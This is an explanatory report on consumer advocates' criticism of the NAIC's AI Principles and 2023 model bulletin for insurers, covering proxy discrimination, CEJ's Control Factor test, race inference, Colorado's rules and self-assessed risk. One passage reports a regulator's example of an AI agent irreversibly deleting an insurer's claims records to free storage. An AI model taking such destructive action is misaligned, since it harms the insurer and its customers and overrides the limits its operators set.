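# Consumer advocates' criticism of how the National Association of Insurance Commissioners regulates insurers' AI

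## What did the NAIC adopt, and who objects to it?

States do most of the insurance regulation in the United States. Each state has its own insurance laws and an insurance department, whose head (usually called the commissioner) oversees insurers' prices, solvency and treatment of customers. These officials draft common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC cannot legislate, and its standards for insurers take effect only as far as each state chooses to use them.

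The NAIC has adopted two general documents on artificial intelligence. Its AI Principles (August 2020) briefly describe the qualities insurers' AI should have. Its model bulletin (December 2023) covers how insurers should manage their AI systems and what regulators may ask about them. Consumer advocates welcomed the Principles but argue that the bulletin fails to carry them out. The most persistent of these critics is Birny Birnbaum, executive director of the Center for Economic Justice (CEJ), a consumer advocacy group.

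The dispute is partly about how much legal force these documents have. Principles state aims and are not binding. In a bulletin, a state's insurance department tells insurers how it interprets existing law. A model bulletin is a template for one, with blanks for the state's name and statutory citations. A model law is a template for a statute, and it binds insurers only in states whose legislatures enact it. Hilton (2023) reported in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over ‘bias’* that Kathleen Birrane, the Maryland commissioner who led the drafting, called the 2023 text "an interpretive bulletin" that each state would consider for itself.

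### Two grounds of unfair discrimination

Insurance law forbids only *unfair* discrimination, because insurers' business depends on charging people different prices. In a September 2023 letter, included in a comment file from the NAIC (2023), CEJ set out two grounds on which discrimination can be unfair.

One ground is cost. An insurer may not treat customers differently when it expects them to cost the same. Suppose an insurer expects two drivers to cost it $900 a year each, but charges one of them $200 more because its software predicts that he will not shop around. Expected cost does not justify the extra $200. NAIC model laws define the prohibited price differences as those that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses," a definition CEJ quoted in one of its letters in the NAIC's *Comments Artificial Intelligence (AI) Principles* (2020).

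The other ground is membership in a protected class, a group defined by a trait such as race, religion or national origin. Insurers cannot use differences in cost to justify treating these groups differently. Even if sound statistics showed that an insurer's Black customers in some city filed costlier claims on average than its white customers, the insurer could not set prices by race.

The hard cases lie between the two, where an insurer uses a factor that correlates with race. The Center for Economic Justice (2020) gave the example of an insurance score that the credit bureau TransUnion built from court records, including charges that courts later dismissed. In Ferguson, Missouri, federal investigators found that Black residents were 67% of the population but 93% of the people police arrested from 2012 to 2014. A score that counts court filings will carry that disparity into insurance prices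 even if race is not an input. According to the Center, insurers' trade groups reply that such factors predict claims and that only explicit and intentional use of race counts as racial discrimination.

CEJ uses "proxy discrimination" to mean the use of a factor that predicts membership in a protected class but not the insurance outcome. It uses "disparate impact" when the factor does predict the outcome but disproportionately affects a protected class. CEJ has not always distinguished the terms (its June 2020 paper treats them as synonyms), and other parties have used them differently.

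### The 2020 AI Principles

An NAIC working group led by Jon Godfread, North Dakota's commissioner, wrote the Principles. ThinkAdvisor's *State Insurance Regulators Post AI Principles Draft* (2019) reports that the group started from a draft by his department. It also borrowed much from the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. Under the Principles' five headings, AI should be fair and ethical; accountable; compliant; transparent; and secure, safe and robust. The Principles apply to "AI actors," which include insurers and the outside firms that sell them data and algorithms. The draft released for comment in July 2020 described the Principles as guidance without the force of law.

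The first heading contains the clause that has mattered most since, under which AI actors should take active steps "to avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes."

Accounts differ on whether the working group adopted that clause before or after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020. CEJ's 2023 letter put the murder after the adoption of the Principles. But a July 2020 letter in the NAIC's own file, from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, dated the working group's approval to June 30, five weeks after the murder. CEJ's own paper of June 18 also opens with Floyd's murder and describes the Principles as still in development. The clause was in the text by the day of the vote, when ACLI welcomed the "reference to proxy discrimination" in a statement. Fifteen states voted in favor and one abstained, according to the law firm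 Faegre Drinker's *NAIC's Artificial Intelligence Working Group Adopts Principles for AI* (2020).

It is unclear when the clause first appeared in a draft. The working group discussed its third draft on May 5, before the murder, and published a fourth some time after that call. A summary of the May 5 discussion on the legal news site JD Supra covers vendors and disclosure but does not mention proxy discrimination, which is weak evidence that the clause was added later. Regulators approved the clause after the murder, and the NAIC's president, Ray Farmer of South Carolina, presented it in August as part of the association's wider work on racial equality, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC Adopts Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). CEJ's mistake about the order does not weaken its argument. If anything, the correct order strengthens it, because it makes the clause one of the commitments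 that CEJ accuses the NAIC of abandoning.

The clause stayed in despite objections in July. In letters to the NAIC, the health insurers' association asked to add "unlawful" before "proxy discrimination," and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) objected that nobody had defined the term. CEJ answered that the term was "crystal clear" and meant discrimination against a protected class by using a stand-in for that class. At a meeting on July 23, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, gave the example of hypertension, which correlates with race but also with smoking, and warned against treating the premium as the cause of a disparity that begins elsewhere. Birnbaum replied that insurers could still use such a variable to the extent that it predicts the insurance outcome, but not to the extent that it correlates with a protected class. Hilton (2020) recorded the exchange in *State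 Insurance Regulators Tangle Again On ‘Proxy Discrimination’*.

The full NAIC adopted the Principles on August 14 without adding the word "unlawful." The adopted sentence opens with "Consistent with the risk-based foundation of insurance," which was not in the July draft, and it still lacks a definition. The life insurers and CEJ could both support the wording while reading it differently. The insurers had already said they took the clause to mean only that AI should not make underwriting decisions that existing law forbids, while CEJ read it as a duty to look for racial bias.

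### The 2023 model bulletin

In December 2022 Birrane, chair of the NAIC's technology committee, announced that members had decided on a bulletin that would set broad expectations for governance and avoid detailed rules. CEJ complained that they had decided this without asking for comment. Most of the critics' detailed letters address the draft of July 17, 2023, which regulators revised before adopting it. At the committee's last meeting, on December 1, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies still objected to the word "bias," which it thought had no basis in the laws behind the bulletin. Birnbaum proposed replacing it with "unfair discrimination." The committee kept "bias" and approved the text, with Iowa abstaining. The full membership adopted it on December 4, unanimously according to BakerHostetler's *NAIC Adopts Model Bulletin on Artificial Intelligence*.

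The text that the NAIC (2023) adopted has four sections. The opening one names the existing laws on which everything else rests, all of them NAIC model laws for which a state fills in its own version:

- the unfair trade practices act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive conduct;
- the unfair claims settlement practices act, which sets standards for investigating and settling claims;
- the corporate governance disclosure act, under which insurers report how they run themselves;
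- the property and casualty rating law, under which rates may not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory";
- the market conduct surveillance law, which gives regulators their framework for examining how insurers treat customers.

Regulators hold that these laws apply whatever tool an insurer uses. A rate that would be unfairly discriminatory if an actuary calculated it by hand is still unfairly discriminatory if a machine-learning model produces it.

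Section 2 defines ten terms, but proxy discrimination is not one of them. The bulletin's summary of the 2020 Principles mentions fairness but does not repeat the clause on proxy discrimination. Section 2 defines an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" as a decision that hurts a consumer *in a way that violates* insurance standards, so a lawful denial or high price does not count.

The main expectation, in Section 3, is that every insurer will have a written program for using AI responsibly, which the bulletin calls an AIS Program. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. It should cover each stage of the business, from marketing and pricing to claims and fraud detection, and each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. It should also provide for telling consumers that AI is in use. An insurer may build the program into its existing risk management or use an outside framework,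 such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

How strict the program needs to be depends on "the Insurer's own assessment" of the risk to consumers. The insurer considers the kind of decision, the possible harm, how much humans take part in the final decision, how explainable the result is to the consumer, and its own reliance on outside data and models. Its controls should include an inventory of its predictive models, checks for model drift (the decay of a model's accuracy as conditions change) and "bias analysis and minimization" for its data. The wording on testing is softer. Regulators "encourage" methods to find errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, and expect validation and retesting "as necessary."

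Many insurers buy their models and data from vendors, whom insurance departments often do not license. The bulletin makes the insurer responsible, and the insurer should check that a vendor's product will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Where "appropriate and available," the insurer's contracts should give it audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The insurer should then use those rights.

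The last section lists what examiners may request in an investigation or a market conduct examination, which is a state's inspection of how an insurer treats its customers. They may ask for the written program, evidence that the insurer follows it, the model inventory, information on the origin and quality of the data behind a particular model, validation and testing records, and vendor contracts and audits. An insurer can expect such questions even if it has no written program. The section also says that insurers may show compliance "through alternative means" and that the regulators do not wish to prescribe specific practices or documents. The bulletin does not limit a department's existing power to investigate or punish.

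### The critics

CEJ has argued the case longest and in most detail. Birnbaum once reviewed insurers' rate filings as a regulator and has been an expert witness on unfair discrimination for decades. His background shows in the group's letters, which rely on statistics and rating law as much as on civil rights. CEJ's 2023 letter included an alternative draft bulletin centered on testing.

The consumer representatives, whom the NAIC appoints to speak for consumers in its proceedings, side with CEJ. They can comment and present but not vote. Five of them, Bridgeland, DeLong, Klein, Kochenburger and Weber, commented jointly on the 2023 draft. At that August's NAIC meeting, Peter Kochenburger, a visiting professor at Southern University Law Center, called the Principles "a far-reaching and frankly, exciting document" whose promise the draft left "largely unfulfilled," according to Hilton (2023),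 *State insurance regulators grapple with how and whether to regulate AI*. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America said at the meeting that the draft told insurers what they already knew. His remarks match passages in CEJ's September letter almost word for word, so the two are better treated as one argument than as independent judgments. A separate group of consumer representatives who work on health insurance sent its own letter.

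The advocates' impatience follows years of NAIC work on race and insurance. In the summer of 2020 the NAIC set up a special committee on the subject, whose tasks included identifying practices that may disadvantage minorities, JD Supra reported at the time. According to CEJ's account in the 2023 NAIC file, the association made real progress on diversity and education, while the work on bias in pricing, claims and marketing went to the technology committee and emerged three years later as the draft bulletin. Industry was also unhappy with the draft, but for opposite reasons. Dave Snyder of APCIA told the August meeting that too many requirements, on vendors for example, would raise costs and leave the public worse off.

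The advocates make three main objections. The bulletin encourages insurers to test their AI for discrimination against protected classes but does not require them to. It lets each insurer judge how risky its own systems are and design its controls to match. And it is only guidance, whereas the Center for Economic Justice had called in June 2020 for a model law for states to enact.

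## Should insurers have to test their AI for discrimination?

CEJ's alternative bulletin would have required every insurer to test every AI system that affects consumers and show that the system does not discriminate unfairly. The regulators' text encourages testing but lets insurers choose the method. The two sides disagree about whether such tests work and about what the law counts as discrimination.

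### Proxies and disparate impact

The Center for Economic Justice (CEJ) first presented its alternative to regulators in August 2023, in a draft titled *Use of Algorithms, Predictive Models and Artificial Intelligence Systems by Regulated Entities*. The draft bars insurers from using a proxy for race or another protected class. CEJ holds that a proxy breaks both rules on unfair discrimination, the one on cost and the one on protected classes, because its apparent link to claims is spurious. Under the draft, disparate impact from factors that do predict the outcome is "not a violation per se," but the insurer should look for other factors that predict about as well and do less harm.

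The Center for Economic Justice (CEJ) had asked for more in June 2020. It wanted regulators to recognize disparate impact explicitly as unfair discrimination, through a model law with safe harbors (protection from liability) for insurers that looked for it and reduced it. CEJ's 2023 draft bulletin does not quite settle the matter, since it still lists disparate impact as one of two types of protected-class unfair discrimination. In his slides for the same August meeting, in the NAIC comment file, Birnbaum also supported recognizing it, arguing that insurers should not be able to do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly. A department that issued CEJ's bulletin would have had to decide which of these positions to take.

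The draft covers more than pricing. Birnbaum was especially worried about fraud detection models, which learn from past investigations. An insurer finds fraud only in the claims it investigates, so if its staff used to pick out Black customers' claims more often, its records will show more fraud among Black customers. A model trained on those records will then flag their claims for investigation more often too. CEJ wanted insurers to test fraud detection systems for racial bias within six months, pricing, underwriting and claims settlement systems within a year, and marketing systems within eighteen months.

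### The Control Factor Approach

CEJ's required test, the Control Factor Approach, borrows a technique insurers already use. An insurer that builds a car insurance model from national data will often include each driver's state as a control variable, so that differences between states' legal systems do not distort the other factors. CEJ would have insurers do the same with race. The insurer first fits its ordinary model:

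y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + e

Here y is the outcome, such as the cost of claims, and the Xs are the insurer's factors. Each b is a coefficient, which measures how much its factor adds to the prediction, and e is whatever the factors leave unexplained. The insurer then adds a variable C for the protected class and fits the model again:

y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + b₄C + e

If a factor was only standing in for race, C takes over its predictive power and its coefficient shrinks toward zero, while a factor unrelated to race keeps its coefficient. Under CEJ's draft, a factor that loses 75% of its predictive power is a proxy, and the insurer may not use it. The model that sets prices never includes C.

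The following numbers are invented. An insurer has 1,000 drivers, half in each of two racial groups, and uses court records to predict what each driver's claims will cost in a year.

| | No court record | Court record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 drivers, $600 each | 100 drivers, $615 each |
| Group B | 100 drivers, $700 each | 400 drivers, $715 each |

Drivers with a court record cost $695 on average and the others $620, so without a control for race, the record seems to add $75. Within either racial group, however, it adds only $15. Controlling for race therefore cuts the coefficient by 80%, from $75 to $15, and CEJ's rule bars the factor. Annual mileage would keep its full coefficient if it had no relation to race or court records.

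Removing the proxy in this example makes prices less accurate, although CEJ argues that removing proxies also improves accuracy. The insurer may not charge by race, so the court record is the only information it has about a real difference in cost. If it drops the record, everyone pays $657.50, and the typical gap between a driver's price and expected cost (the root mean square) widens from $40 to about $55. CEJ has a point about individuals, since a Group A driver with a record has an expected cost of $615 but pays $695, mostly because other people's records correlate with race. But prices as a whole become more accurate only if the correlation was a coincidence in the data that will not recur. CEJ's legal argument is better. A legislature that forbids pricing by race has already accepted some loss of accuracy, and an insurer that prices by a stand-in for race undoes that choice.

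The draft's second numerical rule, for disparate impact, says an insurer should change its model if the change cuts the contribution of the race variable by at least 80% and loses no more than 10% of the model's predictive power. Suppose that replacing one factor cuts b₄ from $100 to $15. The insurer would have to accept the replacement if the model lost 6% of its predictive power, but not if it lost 12%. CEJ does not explain how it chose these thresholds.

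The rule depends on b₄, which measures the difference in cost between groups that the insurer's factors don't explain, not disparate impact as CEJ defines it. If, in the example, a court record added $75 for everyone and race added nothing, Group B would still pay $45 more on average because more of its members have records. That is disparate impact by CEJ's definition, but b₄ would be zero, so the rule would not apply.

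### Testing without knowing anyone's race

Most insurers do not ask customers their race. For the test, CEJ would have insurers infer it from names and addresses using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). This method starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname, then adjusts the odds for the first name and the neighborhood. Suppose half the people with some surname are Black and half are white. If the first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds that the person is Black become two to one. If a Black person is also three times as likely as a white person to live in that neighborhood, the odds become six to one, or a probability of about 86%.

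Such estimates are useful for describing large groups, but their errors weaken CEJ's test considerably. If the insurer in the original example randomly assigned one driver in ten to the wrong group, controlling for inferred race would cut the court record's coefficient by 43%, from $75 to about $43, and a factor that should fail would pass easily. Errors can also make a legitimate location factor look like a proxy, because inferred race depends partly on address and may absorb the effect of a neighborhood's heavy traffic or car theft.

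Another problem is that several correlated factors might each lose half their predictive power, and so survive the 75% rule, yet together reproduce much of the difference between racial groups. Birnbaum saw part of this problem, warning in his slides that removing one factor may simply shift the bias to another and calling for tests of the whole algorithm. CEJ's September version of the draft accordingly bars an entire system if the protected-class variable explains 75% or more of the outcome. That threshold is probably too high to matter in pricing, because whether a driver crashes in a given year is largely chance and no variable will explain three-quarters of it.

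Many machine-learning models, such as those built from hundreds of decision trees, have no coefficients, so there is no b₁ to compare before and after. CEJ would let insurers use another measure of statistical strength, or report a second method alongside the required one. But the common measures of a factor's importance divide it differently among correlated factors, so the same factor's importance could fall by 75% on one measure and 50% on another. Insurers can avoid this problem by comparing the actual decisions for each group, which CEJ's draft also requires once a system is in use. That comparison reveals disparities but doesn't show whether differences in cost account for them.

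The Control Factor Approach would still be useful for finding factors that deserve a closer look, but it is much less reliable as a rule that bans a factor at a fixed percentage.

### Colorado's answer on feasibility

In the July 2023 draft of the model bulletin, regulators wrote that limits on reliable demographic data "make it challenging" to test AI systems directly, so they would also rely on governance and internal controls. CEJ replied in September that this "falsely suggests such testing is not feasible," and that companies had done it for over 40 years under federal laws on credit, employment and insurance. CEJ overstated the regulators' position, since the draft still encouraged testing "where possible." CEJ also argued that one test could serve the whole industry, because every insurer produces the same kinds of outcome: whether an applicant got a policy and at what price, and whether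 the insurer paid a claim and how much.

Colorado's objection was harder to dismiss, because its commissioner, Michael Conway, was a vice chair of the committee writing the bulletin. In a letter that is also in the NAIC file, he asked the committee to delete the sentence. He pointed out that auto insurers already use gender in their prices and that life, auto and health insurers collect age, so insurers don't need to infer either. His department had tried using BIFSG to infer race in life insurance application data, and life insurers had acknowledged that the method was valid for that purpose. Vendors had told the department that they used a similar method to test their own models. Conway wanted the bulletin to state that regulators *expect* testing. If members could not agree on that, he suggested noting that states may differ and that tools for inferring race exist.

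He had some support from Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software to insurers and so has an interest in the matter. It agreed that insurers often lack demographic data but wrote that well-documented statistical methods were available anyway.

In its October draft, the committee replaced the sentence with the encouragement to test. APCIA objected to both changes in a November letter, printed in the NAIC's *Second Draft Comments* (2023). It wrote that the data were as limited as before and that the committee had not explained the "drastic change." It asked the committee to restore the sentence and remove the encouragement, but the committee did neither. CEJ's complaint about feasibility therefore does not apply to the adopted bulletin, but its main complaint, that insurers have no duty to test, still does.

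Colorado has gone further on paper. Its 2021 law, SB 21-169, prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. JD Supra lists the protected traits as race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression. The state's governance rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), focuses more narrowly on race. It requires insurers to have a system for determining whether their data and models may discriminate by race, and to correct any unfair discrimination found "through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division." The rule at first covered only life insurers. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), Colorado extended it to private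 car insurance and health plans from October 15, 2025, and those insurers must show evidence of compliance on request starting July 1, 2026.

Colorado has not yet adopted testing requirements. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, published in September 2023 for life insurers, had sections on estimating race and on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables. Insurers would have had to run the tests every year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). After life insurers asked how to describe tests that no rule had yet defined, the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* excused them from that part of their annual report. The state reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, and the exemption now also covers car and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules for each line of business, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended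 Bulletin B-10.004*. Colorado nevertheless goes beyond the NAIC's bulletin, with more prescriptive requirements and ways to enforce them, according to The Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society.

Neither Colorado nor its insurers appear to have published any test results. Conway's letter is good evidence that insurers can infer race well enough to run a test. Judging by the years since, it is harder to settle which test they must run and what result counts as a failure. Other states are also considering requirements. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a proposal in December 2026. But a duty to test AI does not necessarily include testing for racial discrimination, since models also need checks for accuracy and drift.

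### The insurers' case

The fullest industry argument came from the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), in a September 2023 letter. The July draft defined "bias" as differential treatment that favors or disfavors a person, group or attribute. NAMIC answered that treating people differently is part of an insurer's business. It quoted a brief to the US Supreme Court in which the NAIC itself called risk selection "the very essence of the business of insurance." It also quoted a 1976 Oregon decision that distinguished the ban on *unfair* discrimination in insurance from the ban on all discrimination in public accommodations. Under the draft's definition, an insurer told to minimize bias would have to minimize its own risk classification.

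NAMIC then said that, as it understood the law, a factor is lawful if it has a demonstrable correlation with risk and is not itself a protected class, no matter whom it affects. The Center for Economic Justice reported in 2020 that APCIA took this view even of a factor that matched race exactly.

Much of the disagreement is about what "based upon" means in the NAIC's model rating law, which bars risk classifications "based upon" race. NAMIC reads this as a ban on using race as a factor. CEJ's draft defines the similar phrase "on the basis of" to include indirect discrimination, so that a factor with the same effect as intentional discrimination is also unlawful. Under CEJ's reading, an insurer must test for proxies to know whether it is obeying the law, whereas NAMIC's reading allows the proxies such a test would look for. Because a bulletin cannot change a statute, NAMIC's objection has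 some force wherever a state's courts have not adopted CEJ's reading. NAMIC also warned that testing would be imprecise and would expose insurers to liability. An insurer that finds a racial disparity in its prices creates evidence that could be used against it.

According to Birnbaum, the trade groups also argue that if regulators limit the factors insurers may use, low-risk customers will subsidize high-risk ones and insurers will end in financial ruin. In the invented example, if the insurer can't use court records, each driver without one pays $37.50 more than such drivers cost on average, and each driver with one pays $37.50 less. The predicted ruin would come from adverse selection, in which overcharged customers leave for a competitor and the insurer keeps those who cost more than they pay.

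CEJ replied that the purpose of insurance is to pool risks so that as many people as possible have financial security, and that classifying risks is only a means to that end. It conceded that some classification is necessary to prevent adverse selection. But if insurers needed unlimited classification, every insurer would use every available factor, and markets would collapse in states that restrict some of them. Birnbaum observed that neither happens. This is a good answer to the prediction of ruin, but it shows only that markets can survive the subsidy, not that there is none. Whether the subsidy is worth paying to keep race out of prices is for legislatures to decide.

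CEJ also pointed to New York, which began to let car insurers use occupation and education to set prices only if they could show that these factors did not unfairly discriminate against protected classes. According to CEJ, insurers then stopped using them. The factors may have been unable to meet that standard, as CEJ implies, or insurers may have decided that proving it was not worth the trouble.

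### The word "bias"

CEJ and the insurers both objected to the term "bias" in the bulletin. In its September letter, CEJ called the draft's phrase "unfair bias that leads to unfair discrimination" awkward and confusing, and asked why regulators needed a new term when the statutes already had one. NAMIC asked regulators to use "unfair discrimination" instead. In November, ACLI said the term "bias analysis" was unclear, and APCIA wanted the bulletin to specify that it meant bias in the technical, not the political, sense.

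Regulators removed the definition of "bias" but left the word in five places, Hilton reported. At the December 1 meeting, NAMIC repeated its objection, and Birnbaum proposed "unfair discrimination" instead. Ommen, whose state abstained from the vote, thought it might be better to delete "bias" because "we don't really have agreement on what it is." He also doubted that regulators were ready to identify some of AI's unintentional effects. The committee also considered "statistical bias" but left the text unchanged so that states could have the guidance sooner, according to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023). Birrane said the drafters had worked closely with the NAIC's actuaries to be precise about terms and saw no need for a new definition.

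Because of the committee's choice, the adopted bulletin encourages insurers to test for "bias" without defining it. An insurer could reasonably take the word to mean a model's tendency to predict too high or too low, test only for that, and never examine the model's results by race. Birnbaum's wording would not have ended the argument, since CEJ counts proxies as unfair discrimination and NAMIC does not.

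## Does the bulletin leave insurers to police themselves?

The bulletin describes how an insurer should manage its AI systems, but not what results those systems should produce for customers. An insurer could follow it closely, with a written program, a supervising committee and a full inventory of models, and still use a claims model that offers Black customers less. CEJ objects that regulators would be checking the insurer's paperwork when they could be checking its decisions.

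### Procedures and results

In its September 2023 letter in the NAIC comment file, CEJ called model governance "essential, but not sufficient." Regulators had started with procedures and left each insurer to decide what those procedures should achieve. CEJ wanted regulators to start with the results they expected, such as claim payments free of racial bias, and require insurers to measure them. Each insurer would then build its governance around the measurements.

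CEJ traced the regulators' approach to ACLI, which had proposed overseeing AI much as regulators oversee cybersecurity and the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). In an ORSA, an insurer evaluates its own risks and whether it has enough capital to survive them. CEJ thought this approach suited rare failures. Few insurers become insolvent or suffer a data breach, so regulators have few outcomes to measure and must judge insurers' precautions instead. But insurers' AI systems produce "billions of actual consumer outcomes annually," which regulators could compare across companies.

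That is a good argument about pricing and routine claims, but it is weaker for rare, severe failures, which AI can also cause. According to the minutes of an August 2026 meeting (NAIC, 2026), Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada described an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims records to free up storage. Comparing past claim payments would not reveal this risk. The insurer has to limit what the agent can do, which is a matter of governance.

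At the same meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency, gave some support to CEJ's doubts about written procedures. He said that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice, and that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to changes is weak evidence of control. He would ask an insurer for an example of a person overruling the system. When Ommen of Iowa asked whether written procedures were becoming common, Imsirovic said he had not seen much documentation, and that the most consistent answer he heard was that a human is in the loop. His impressions come mostly from conversations, since AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information. He wanted proof that controls work, which is different from CEJ's comparison of results by race.

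### The comparison with risk-based capital

In its best-developed argument, CEJ compares AI with risk-based capital, the common formula regulators use to judge insurers' financial strength. The formula puts a dollar charge on each kind of risk, such as falling investments or unexpectedly high claims. It then combines most of the charges by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because the losses are unlikely to happen all at once. In a simplified case, charges of $60 million and $80 million combine to $100 million. Half of that, $50 million, is the benchmark. An insurer with less than 200% of the benchmark must give its regulator a plan for improvement, so an insurer with $90 million in capital, or 180%, would have to submit one. Below 70%, the regulator must normally take control.

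CEJ asked regulators to imagine replacing the formula with each insurer's own process for measuring its capital needs. Financial examiners would have no standard for judging financial strength and would have to review every insurer's "bespoke approach" individually. CEJ said this "wouldn't make any sense," and argued that the draft bulletin took the same approach to unfair discrimination.

The critics also doubted that insurance departments have the staff for such reviews. When an insurer designs its own testing method, the examiner must learn how it works, judge whether it could detect discrimination, and check whether the insurer applied it properly. Little of that work helps with the next insurer, which will have a different method. With a common measure, the examiner could compare companies immediately and spend time on the outliers.

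The comparison partly supports CEJ, since solvency regulators use a common formula alongside the insurer's own assessment rather than relying on self-assessment alone. But CEJ went too far in writing that the outcomes of AI systems are "more clearly defined" than those of risk-based capital. AI outcomes are easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose an insurer pays 92% of white customers' claims and 86% of Black customers' claims. The gap could come from a biased model or from differences in the policies and claims, and CEJ and the insurers disagree about which explanations the law accepts. The capital formula works because regulators agreed in advance on the charges and thresholds.

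A more modest version of CEJ's idea would avoid much of this problem. Regulators could treat a large racial disparity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. Capital ratios work similarly, since an insurer and its regulator must act when the ratio is low, even though a low ratio does not prove that the insurer will fail. Regulators would still have to choose a threshold for disparities, but an imperfect one would do less harm.

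### Who decides which systems are risky?

CEJ called the July 2023 draft "deeply flawed" for letting insurers assess the risk of their own AI systems. Insurers can justify fewer controls for systems they rate as low risk, so they have a reason to give low ratings. CEJ wanted regulators to decide the level of risk and to treat every consumer-facing system as high risk. Its examples included a marketing algorithm that withholds essential products based on race, software that drafts misleading policy language, and a chatbot whose wrong answers cause customers to lose benefits.

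The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, argued in the same file that controls should increase with the potential harm. It wrote that a high-risk system would reasonably need a review committee drawn from several disciplines, but a system in a test environment might not if members never see it, it uses no sensitive data and it does not directly affect them.

CEJ could accept that example, because its rule covers only consumer-facing systems. The two sides disagree about modest systems that customers do use, such as a chatbot that answers common questions. Imsirovic counted these among the lower-stakes uses, and Stolyarov considered a chatbot's mistakes correctable because an employee can step in. But somebody has to notice the mistake first. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy excludes storm damage, she may never file a claim.

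Even if every system were high risk, CEJ's rule would let insurers set priorities, because CEJ uses "high risk" to mean that the insurer must test the system for unfair discrimination, not that every system needs identical controls. But the label would no longer help an insurer decide where to assign its best people. Imsirovic offered a finer scale with five factors: the importance of the decision, how much the system can do alone, whether the insurer can explain the result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on a vendor. Such a scale would address insurers' concern about excessive rules, but it would address CEJ's concern only if regulators applied the scale themselves or checked how insurers applied it.

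ACLI asked for more than proportionate rules. In a November 2023 letter published by the NAIC (2023), it asked regulators to exclude "models using traditional actuarial techniques" from the second draft's definition of AI systems. That could have put many conventional pricing models outside the bulletin's scope, whatever their effect on customers. The adopted definition has no such exclusion.

### What changed between the drafts

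The five consumer representatives who wrote jointly in 2023 asked for a required written AIS Program, more transparency for consumers, and a right for regulators to audit vendors, and they got part of each request.

CEJ described the governance procedures in the July draft as "voluntary." In the October draft, regulators wrote that all insurers "are expected to develop, implement, and maintain a written program," and kept that expectation in the final text. An insurer may still use other means to show that it obeys the law, so the expectation, though firm, is not a requirement.

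The October draft also added a clause that an insurer's program should provide for telling affected consumers that AI is in use and giving them "appropriate levels of information" depending on the stage of the insurance process. ACLI accepted the notice but asked regulators to delete the rest, because no existing law required insurers to give potential customers that information. The committee kept both parts, but the clause lets insurers decide what is appropriate and gives consumers no right to see or correct the data behind a decision.

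The representatives made less progress on vendors. Birrane had said in December 2022 that members strongly preferred to make insurers responsible for vendors rather than regulate unlicensed vendors directly. The adopted bulletin follows that preference, and the audit rights it recommends for vendor contracts belong to insurers, not regulators. ACLI warned that some vendors would refuse to give insurers information they considered proprietary, and proposed letting those vendors send it directly to the regulator. That would help examiners when an insurer cannot get the information, but only if the vendor agrees.

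CEJ got almost none of what it wanted on risk ratings. The July draft referred to the insurer's assessment of the risk "posed by its use of an AI System." The final text refers specifically to the risk to consumers but still leaves the assessment to the insurer.

The consumer representatives who work on health insurance raised claim denials and the burden of proof. A patient who is denied coverage for a treatment usually cannot inspect the model or its data, so if the patient must prove that the system erred, the insurer will tend to win. Under the adopted bulletin, regulators can ask an insurer for its records on a model, but the bulletin does not assign the burden of proof when a patient disputes a denial.

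CEJ had predicted that comments would not change the bulletin's general approach. The revisions were more than cosmetic, but they left that approach in place. The NAIC lists thirteen commenters on the second draft, of which eleven are companies or industry groups, two are state insurance departments, and none are consumer groups.

### The AI Systems Evaluation Tool

The bulletin tells insurers what examiners may ask about AI, but examiners still needed a practical way to ask. In the summer of 2025, an NAIC working group proposed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires that regulators may use but do not have to, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The group has since renamed it. The version released for comment in September 2026, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four exhibits:

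| Exhibit | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each part of its business, how many models affect consumers or finances, and an inventory with a risk level for each model |
| B | Its AIS Program, in a narrative or a checklist |
| C | Details of its high-risk models, including their purpose, limits, testing and any regulatory action over them |
| D | The kinds of data its models use, and where the data came from |

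An examiner would usually start with Exhibit A and use the insurer's answers to decide whether to continue. An insurer with few or low-risk systems might never have to complete the other three exhibits.

Twelve states have tried the tool: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the pilot began in March and was to run through September. Some states added the questions to examinations of insurers' finances or treatment of customers, and others sent them as a separate inquiry. State officials met almost weekly to compare experiences, and Florida's representative called the process effective.

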